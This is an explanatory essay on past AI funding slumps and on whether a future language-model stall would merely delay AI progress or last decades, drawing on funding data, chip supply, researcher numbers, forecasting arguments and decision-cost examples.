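The investor Ruchir Sharma, quoted by The Week, expects the damage from a burst AI bubble to be "severe but not permanent". The largest attempt to test such claims on past AI investment is a dataset that Huxiu published in December 2026. Dongcha Beating, a Chinese media outlet, compiled it from 4,899 sources. It covers 914 companies, 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and price histories for 246 listed companies, and it divides seventy years of AI into at least fifteen themes, such as expert systems, computer vision and self-driving.

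The main finding of one analysis is that investors leave individual AI themes far more often than they leave AI as a whole. A theme's funding fell by more than half in 14 of the 84 cases where it could be compared with the year before. Funding fell 86% for AI in office software after 2021 and 67% for computer vision after 2020. According to the Stanford AI Index, total private investment in AI fell only 28%, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, and then reached $344.7 billion in 2025. Some themes recovered, including AI chips, where companies raised $0.9 billion in 2023 and $15.4 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

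The compilers make one exception, for the late 1980s, when they think both money and people left AI. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, the year Symbolics filed for bankruptcy.

Some of their methods hold up well. They adjusted funding for inflation, and they used the Kaplan–Meier estimate to find how long companies take to reach a value of $1 billion, counting those that have not got there as censored. Their finding that companies kept about 10% of public promises on time also rests on a sensible denominator, 13 of the 124 promises with a known outcome or an expired date, rather than all 239. But the conclusion about money has four weaknesses:

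- The compilers chose companies that mattered in each theme from industry rankings, stock exchange listings, lists of failed companies and research reports. This favours the well-known, and nobody has a full list to compare it with.
- The totals for AI come from a separate source that begins in 2013. "Never fell by half" therefore covers about a dozen years, nearly all of them during one boom.
- They have no comparable investment totals for the 1990s and 2000s, when the field was still recovering. The claim that money has not left AI as a whole since the late 1980s goes beyond the evidence for those decades.
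- They measured how much each theme received, and did not track individual investors from one theme to another. By their own account, the surge since 2025 came from sovereign funds, cloud companies and chipmakers, which are different investors from the venture funds that backed office software in 2021.

At most, the data show that since 2013, whenever one part of AI lost funding, another part gained new money. This helps in judging a single company or theme. A theme lost more than half its funding in about one year out of six, so such falls are common and aren't a sign of an AI winter.

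The spread of funding across different areas of AI offers less protection against a stall in language models, because they now receive most of the money. Companies building the most advanced models raised $294 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, while self-driving, AI chips and AI drug discovery raised about $43 billion in total. If the model companies lost half their funding, other areas would have to raise an extra $147 billion to keep the total steady, more than three times what those three raised. The chip companies would also be losing their best customers.

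## How research would continue in a language-model stall

If other parts of AI could not replace the money that language model companies lost, researchers would have less funding, as they did in the 1970s and 1990s. Research continued then because computers kept getting cheaper, a few groups had other sources of income, and there were several methods to try. Some of those conditions have changed, and language models have added new ones. The effect of each change depends on whether investors leave or keep funding language models that have stopped improving.

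| Difference from earlier slumps | Effect on the stall if money keeps coming | Effect if money leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies pay for much of the progress in chips | Little | Lengthens it |
| The field has many more researchers | Shortens it | Shortens it, but by less |
| A few companies and one method dominate | Lengthens it | Unclear, because a bust would free people and chips |
| AI systems do part of the research | Shortens it slightly | Shortens it slightly |
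| Trained models keep working without upkeep | Little | Mixed |

### Who pays for faster chips

In 1984 IBM had a program that could transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence, according to Communications of the ACM. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could take usable dictation. If a night is eight hours and a sentence takes five seconds to say, transcription had to become almost 6,000 times faster to keep up with a speaker. Better programs account for some of that, but much of it came from faster processors that speech researchers did not have to fund, because people were buying them for offices and homes. Neural network researchers later benefited in the same way from graphics cards that people bought to play video games.

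AI companies now pay for much of the progress in chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while smartphones brought in 22%, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Market Business News, which notes that the high-performance computing category is broader than AI, reports 68% and 21% for the third quarter in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets, so those markets look unlikely to make up for a sharp fall in AI orders.

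A bust would take years to affect the chips themselves. Wei said a new generation now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high-volume production. TSMC plans to start volume production of its next generation, A14, in 2028 and of two variants in 2029. A14 should use 25% to 30% less power than TSMC's newest chips at the same speed. If AI spending collapsed in 2027, TSMC would probably finish A14 because it would already have paid for most of the development.

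New factories are less certain. Wei said the schedule for TSMC's additional Arizona plants would depend on the market. The market analyst Zavier Wong expects chipmakers to "feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slow their spending, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). The chips most at risk are therefore the generations due in the 2030s, which researchers would need during a long stall.

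### How long a hundredfold increase takes

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. The time required is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so the same increase takes much longer when growth slows.

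| Yearly growth | What grows at this rate | Years for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Computing power used to train leading models since 2020 | 2.9 |
| 2.5 times | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 times | Total AI computing power if spending froze (rough average) | 13.7 |
| 1.3 times | Computing power that a fixed sum buys | 17.6 |

The 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the 1.3 from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts the yearly improvement in chips' value for money at about 30%. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, total computing power would at first grow faster than 30%, because each year's new chips would add a lot to a stock that is still small. It would grow by about 78% in the first year and 57% in the second, then slow towards 30%. The stock would reach a hundred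 times its present size after about 14 years, or 15 if companies retired chips after five years, which is an average growth rate of about 1.4 times a year.

If spending halved and stayed there, the wait would be only about two and a half years longer, the time it takes for a dollar to buy twice as much computing power. Most of the delay comes from spending no longer growing, which can happen without a crash.

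These figures are for all AI chips together, and developers could train larger models for a while by using a bigger share of them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. Raising that share to 25% would give a run ten times as much computing power without any new chips, but a developer could do this only once. Lengthening training runs would allow less growth. They have been getting about 40% longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months, the longest worthwhile duration, around 2027.

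### Limits on growth before 2030

Computing power may grow more slowly even if investors stay. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that the computing power used to train the largest models will keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, reaching about 1,000 times that of the leading models at the time of the report. But the forecast assumes that investment keeps growing. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible threats to the trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

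Another Epoch AI analysis, from September 2025, gives a reason investment could slow. Developers can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one or two years to build and a new chip factory four or five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and seeing whether it pays. Careful investors would wait for that result before paying for the next step. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch acknowledges that the effect could be half as large.

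The third limit is the size of the chip supply. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, by computing power. Their share has been rising because their computing power grows about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's, and fourfold growth would require global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to the analysis, this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

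A scaling stall could therefore begin with spending at a record level. Epoch does not expect progress to stop if growth slows, because chips would keep improving and developers can still train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. Better engineering also allows the same computing power to run more AI agents. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

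### Many more researchers

In 1986, 5,334 people attended the main American AI conference. For a rough modern comparison, Communications of the ACM reports that the paper on the 2012 ImageNet winner had more than 150,000 citations by 2024. If each citing paper had four authors and the average author wrote ten of them, about 60,000 people have published work that draws on it. Both assumptions are guesses, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, the real number would still exceed the 1986 attendance.

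Attendance at that conference had fallen 74% by 1993. If the same share of the 60,000 left, about 15,500 would remain, nearly three times the 1986 peak. If ending a stall takes a certain amount of research, this is a strong reason to expect a shorter stall.

The older stalls only partly support the idea that more researchers would end a stall sooner. A larger field might have found backpropagation sooner, but more people would not have helped machine translation as much, because the statistical approach had to wait for digital text and faster computers. Today's researchers also need a lot of computing power for their experiments, so if they had less of it, much of the extra workforce would be waiting for chips.

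The workforce is also less American than it was. Stanford HAI finds that China produces the most AI publications and had 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Much of the field would continue through an American slump, as much machine translation research did after the American cuts.

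### Variety after the 1987 bust, and concentration now

Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI "became more pluralistic" after the expert systems market collapsed, because people lost faith in the dominant approach and made room for other approaches. Rodney Brooks of MIT argued that robots should react directly to their surroundings, as insects do, without first building a detailed model of the world. Other researchers used genetic algorithms, which try many candidate solutions and recombine the best ones. Judea Pearl of the University of California developed Bayesian networks, which link beliefs by probability and update them as evidence arrives.

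Some of these approaches led to useful products, such as the robot vacuum cleaners that Brooks's company sold by the millions. But only neural networks took over the field, which is a good argument for trying many methods at once.

However, most of these alternatives existed before the bust. Pearl was working on his networks by the mid-1980s, and IBM's statistical methods and backpropagation also predate 1987. The bust brought them attention and recruits. A language-model stall could do the same for other methods only if they already exist in some form when the stall begins.

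Research on large models is now highly concentrated. The AI Index counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities one. Most of the rest were joint projects. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95. By Epoch AI's count, five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch's list of notable models is a poor guide to where new ideas come from, though. Its staff choose models for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation, so the list favours finished systems. A similar list from the 1970s would have left out Paul Werbos's early version of backpropagation.

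The five best-resourced developers also probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest goes to smaller language model companies and to systems for images, sound, biology, robotics and choosing what people see online. Many of these systems rely on the transformer, the network design behind language models. A stall caused by a shortage of good text could leave work on biology or robotics unaffected, but one caused by the limits of the transformer would affect much of that work too.

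Testing a rival method also takes far more computing power than it did in 2012. Training that year's ImageNet winner took at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, the most its two graphics cards could do in a week. The largest training run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 260 million times as many. An outside group that rents 1,000 powerful chips for two months can do about 10²⁴ operations, about 1/500 of Grok 4's total. Small tests are enough for some ideas, but according to *AI in 2030*, the training method behind reasoning models began to work well only once the underlying models were large enough. A group testing a similar idea on 1,000 chips might wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

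A crash could make such tests cheaper. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply, so outsiders have to bid against the largest companies. By the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100s. If a bust left 1% of these chips idle for two months, that 1% could do about a third of Grok 4's training in that time. The opportunity would be limited, since chips may be useful for as little as two years. Even so, the kind of variety Haigh describes seems more likely after a crash than in a stall where large companies keep paying to improve the existing method.

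### AI systems that do AI research

Researchers in earlier winters had no AI systems that could do much of their work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

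OpenAI and Anthropic each measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models as raters. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in on more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, independently tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with an OpenAI model and got a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, but they fit OpenAI's own description of a system that carries out tasks people have already defined.

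Even taken at face value, the 26% implies a modest gain. If this work took no human time and the other 74% took as long as before, the same staff would finish about 35% more work. The gain would be larger if the share kept rising, but the share has risen because models improved, and a stall would end that improvement.

A model that can write and run an experiment today could still do so in a stall, and people would probably get better at using it. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year. That pace would probably slow, but even ordinary improvements in chips would keep reducing the price.

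A scenario in which AI progress stalls in 2028 assumes that AI assistance was not enough to prevent the stall. It would be inconsistent to expect the same assistance to end the stall quickly, unless it was good at something researchers had not yet asked of it. One possibility is searching old research. Language models are already good at finding relevant work in a large literature, so if the solution is already in print, they might find it sooner than researchers found Werbos's method from the 1970s, which went unnoticed for about a decade. The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is discouraging, however, if the solution depends on choosing a new direction.

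### Models that keep working

DEC had to revise XCON's rules constantly to keep it useful. A trained language model is a file of numbers, and a copy will work just as well in ten years if someone has a computer to run it on. Its knowledge of events and software will go out of date, but users can give it current documents.

Running the model is also cheap compared with training it. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that GPT-5 used about 22 watt-hours for a medium-length prompt and answer. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million such exchanges would cost about $2,200, though the chips and buildings cost more. A company that stopped all research could therefore keep serving its customers, as long as it could cover those costs and its debts.

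Access to a model depends on who has a copy of its connection strengths, or weights. Of the 95 notable models in 2025, 45 were available only through an online connection that the developer controlled and could switch off. The next largest group had "open weights", which anyone could download and use without restriction. Epoch's newsletter describes open models such as DeepSeek as not far behind the best in quality. If a leading company went bankrupt, users might lose its models, but they could turn to others nearly as good.

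This durability would help research by leaving scientists a capable tool and a base on which to test new ideas, whereas many expert systems fell out of use within a few years. But old models would also compete with new ones. In a stall, a new model is by definition only slightly better, and few customers would pay much more for it than for a free one they already have, so developers would struggle to recover the cost of training it.

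A file of connection strengths also doesn't contain instructions for making another model. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. If a laboratory closed, its models might survive while its methods remained in private files and the memories of former staff. Other groups would have to rediscover those methods, much as NASA has had to relearn parts of how to fly people to the Moon.

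## Whether the record supports calling a stall a delay or a reprieve

If language models stalled, the field would have more researchers and better tools than in any earlier slump, but companies would keep more of their methods secret. People who cite the AI winters rarely go into such details. They argue that AI has always come back, so it would come back again.

### The argument from history, step by step

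Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Every broad stall in AI so far has ended.
2. Nobody planned the endings.
3. The next stall would be of the same kind.
4. So people should treat it as temporary.

Every broad stall in AI has ended, but the only undisputed example is the slump after 1986. Even that was a stall in funding and interest, since the best systems kept improving on some important tasks. Narrower stalls don't always end. Hand-written rules, for example, haven't returned as AI's leading method in 39 years.

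Past AI winters mostly ended without a plan. The 2012 ImageNet result relied on the kind of graphics cards sold to gamers, and translation programs learned from parliamentary proceedings that Canada published in two languages for its citizens. The closest thing to a plan was the small neural network programme that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding in 2004. A stall can therefore end without a rescue scheme, but nobody can predict when.

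The next stall would probably differ in kind from past ones, given how much the field's funding and size have changed. Some of these changes would shorten a stall and others would lengthen it. Only two past cases, machine translation and neural networks, were capability stalls of known length.

The last step is the weakest because the premises don't specify how long a stall would last. A stall of two years and one of 39 years are both "temporary", so the premises could all be true without helping someone who has to decide what to do for the next five years.

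### Why a stall might last only a few years

Some people expect any stall to be short because the goal of building general AI would outlive any particular method. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a forum post, notes that OpenAI and DeepMind did not set out to make chatbots. Less money might slow them down, but it would not change their goal. The post raises the possibility that a winter could "just mean AGI in 2040 instead of 2030".

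Scott Alexander makes a more detailed case in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that even if language models can never become AGI, as some people claim, AGI isn't necessarily far off, because the wait depends on how big the missing idea is.

Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for processes that nobody understands. It predicts that a wait will go on for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer dates from 2017, so the next idea of that size should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, dates from 2010, so the next idea of that size should take about sixteen. The law also gives a 25% chance of an idea as big as the transformer within about three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five. He regards these waits as upper bounds because the field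 has grown so fast.

He also expects companies to move quickly if scaling stalls. He predicts "a few months of confusion" while they try proposals "that they already have lying around". Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computing power.

He has a good point that a new idea today would not have to wait for fast computers, as statistical translation did. But researchers can also fail to recognise a good idea, as they did with Paul Werbos's method for training multilayer networks. Companies may well already have the right proposal without knowing which one it is.

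Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between multilayer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The gaps after that are seven, five and two years, but the later landmarks are smaller steps, so the shorter gaps may not mean that progress is accelerating. The latest landmark, from 2024, is training models to reason through a problem before answering, which builds on the transformer.

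Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the risks of advanced AI, believes that language models will never become transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world. In Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he disputes the common assumption that this puts such AI decades away, arguing that "10 or 20 years is more than enough time" for researchers to invent, refine and scale up methods that barely exist yet. He also guesses that work on larger models competes with work on new methods, so a halt to scaling would speed up the search for alternatives.

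Byrnes claims less than Alexander. He says only that nobody can be confident of a longer wait. In June 2026 he added that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs are still getting better every year and are not going to take over the world. Language models could likewise keep improving at what they do well and never acquire the abilities they lack. If he is right, a stall might not appear in benchmark scores at all.

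### Why a stall might last decades

A stall could last decades if language models lack something essential and researchers need a long time to find it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a prominent advocate of the first claim. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a premise he had "long argued was unlikely to succeed". In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he concludes that to build AGI "we are going to need to learn something from humans", including how they reason and understand the physical world.

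Gary Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call such approaches "the most promising path" to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. In a 2026 interview, he said that major AI companies had quietly begun to use symbolic methods, for example in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code (summarised in Antithesis, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*).

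The case for a long stall is weaker if researchers have known about the missing ingredient since the 1950s and companies are already adding it, because they don't have to spend decades searching for it. Marcus may still be right that neural networks alone are not enough, but his argument doesn't show how long a stall would last.

People can doubt language models without expecting a long wait for human-level AI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and another critic of language models, said in 2025 that human-level AI was not centuries away: "It may not be decades. It's several years." Benjamin Todd quotes him in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

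The 2025 forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* comes closer to predicting that AGI is decades away. It called progress "pretty slow and incremental" and cited surveys in which experts and skilled forecasters put AGI "closer to 50 or 100 years" away. Its description of progress has not held up. According to Todd, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete was doubling every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

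Expert estimates have also moved, though not as far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. That is 24 years away, so "decades" is still a mainstream answer.

Aircraft speed is the best example of a successor technology failing to arrive. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) describes three or four generations of aircraft technology, from propellers to jets, each introduced when the previous one reached its limit. After the final generation, nobody had enough reason to pay for another. Stronger demand makes this less likely in AI, but the example shows that several successful replacements in a row don't guarantee another.

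### Why powerful AI might come soon or much later

Todd's argument depends on inputs, not on whether language models have the right design. He thinks developers cannot keep increasing computing power and research staff at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI becomes good enough by then to sustain its own progress, "or progress will start to slow".

AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so their production can double only once more before the industry needs new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips and come from a single company, ASML. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also get 30% better each year, computing power would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

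Computing power now roughly triples every year, so it grows about ninefold in two years. If it grew by a factor of 1.56 a year, the same increase would take about five years. Todd estimates that progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if the number of researchers also stopped growing quickly.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of training. He estimates that the biggest training run cost about $3 million to $5 million in 2020 and that the cost has since risen a few hundredfold. Another such rise would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which he thinks the technology companies could not afford. In remarks quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*, he predicts "a bit of an AI winter" if AI hasn't transformed the economy by then, after which AGI "could take quite a long time".

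Todd published his argument in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The earlier version, *The case for AGI by 2030*, also said that the basic drivers could not keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Between the two versions, AI improved much faster than he expected. In August 2025 he forecast scores of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026. Faster progress makes the early outcome more likely, but it does little to increase the supply of lithography machines.

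Todd's forecast includes a middle case between powerful AI arriving soon and arriving much later. He gives about 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one in which powerful AI arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a long wait. His estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The bottlenecks might also ease, because trillions of dollars in AI revenue would pay for many new factories and power plants. He expects that most obstacles can eventually be overcome, though they could push AGI into the late 2030s.

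The AI winters are not evidence for or against this argument, because computers kept getting faster and cheaper through all of them. A slowdown caused by scarce computing power would be new.

### The same odds for two planning periods

Under Lindy's law, if the last step of a given size came *t* years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within *x* years is *x*/(*x* + *t*), so the chance depends on the planning period. The transformer came 9 years ago, which gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance of another step that size within three years, as Alexander says. The table applies the same formula to four of his landmarks.

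| A step as big as | Years since then | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to reason (2024) | 2 | 71% | 94% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 36% | 77% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 24% | 65% |
| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 | 8% | 34% |

Suppose that AI has stalled and needs an idea as big as the transformer. There is a 64% chance that the stall will last more than five years, so for a ministry with a five-year programme it is probably a reprieve. There is a 77% chance that progress will resume within 30 years, so for a university planning for its students' 30-year careers the same stall is probably a delay. The record of past AI episodes is similar. Of six funding stalls, one ended within five years and four more ended within thirty.

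The size of the missing idea can matter just as much. A stall is probably a delay for both the ministry and the university if AI needs only another step like the one in 2024, but probably a reprieve for both if it needs something as basic as multilayer networks.

These percentages are rough. Lindy's law is meant for people who know nothing else about the process, and the calculation assumes that progress resumes as soon as the idea appears. Backpropagation shows that progress can resume much later.

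### What each mistake costs

Deciding what to do takes more than knowing which outcome is more likely. Suppose a government agency spends $10 million a year training inspectors and developing tests to prepare for more capable AI. When progress stalls, the agency considers closing the programme for five years. If it does, and progress resumes in that time, being unprepared causes $500 million in harm. The dollar amounts are invented, and the 36% comes from the transformer row.

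| Decision | Progress resumes within 5 years (36%) | Stall lasts longer (64%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the programme | $50 million | $50 million, spent too early | $50 million |
| Close the programme | $500 million | Nothing | About $180 million |

The agency should keep the programme even though the stall will probably outlast the five years. Closing it would make sense only if being unprepared would do less than about $140 million of harm, the point at which the average costs of keeping and closing it are equal.

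A power company might reasonably do the opposite. Suppose it can build a $1 billion plant for new data centres, and would gain $400 million if AI progress resumes within five years but lose $600 million otherwise. At the same odds it would lose about $240 million on average, so it should wait. Its worse mistake would be to treat a reprieve as a delay, the reverse of the agency's.

### How people have used lulls

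There is little evidence that anyone used the older slumps to prepare for what came next. DARPA, for example, began requiring common tests for speech recognition only after it started funding the field again. California did better with self-driving cars, keeping its permit system running while investment collapsed, and was able to suspend Cruise's permits. But those cars were already on the road, so the state was responding to an existing danger rather than preparing for a future one.

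More recently, people have mistaken brief lulls, or steady progress, for the end of the boom. In the summer of 2024 the writer Ed Zitron said that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* replies that by almost every metric AI progressed much faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before. Alexander describes a team from the Wharton business school that fitted curves to measurements of AI capability in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was well above their curve.

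During one such lull, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, which quotes him, objects that people were using claims like this to make policy as if AGI were certainly decades away. By early 2026, according to Todd, many software engineers thought AI agents had become reliable enough to be extremely useful.

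A longer stall would give people more time to work on AI safety but might leave less money for it. In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd points out that AI safety donors hold much of their wealth in assets that would fall with AI shares, so their capital might halve. He also expects the public to see people who warned about AI as alarmists, and policy changes to become harder for some years. Leicht, too, argues in *Bubble Politics* that a market correction would hurt AI policy, more so than AI progress.

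A crash might also weaken companies that lobby against regulation, which would make new rules easier to pass. But regulators would still need staff and budgets to write and enforce the rules, and governments cut both most easily when a problem no longer seems urgent.
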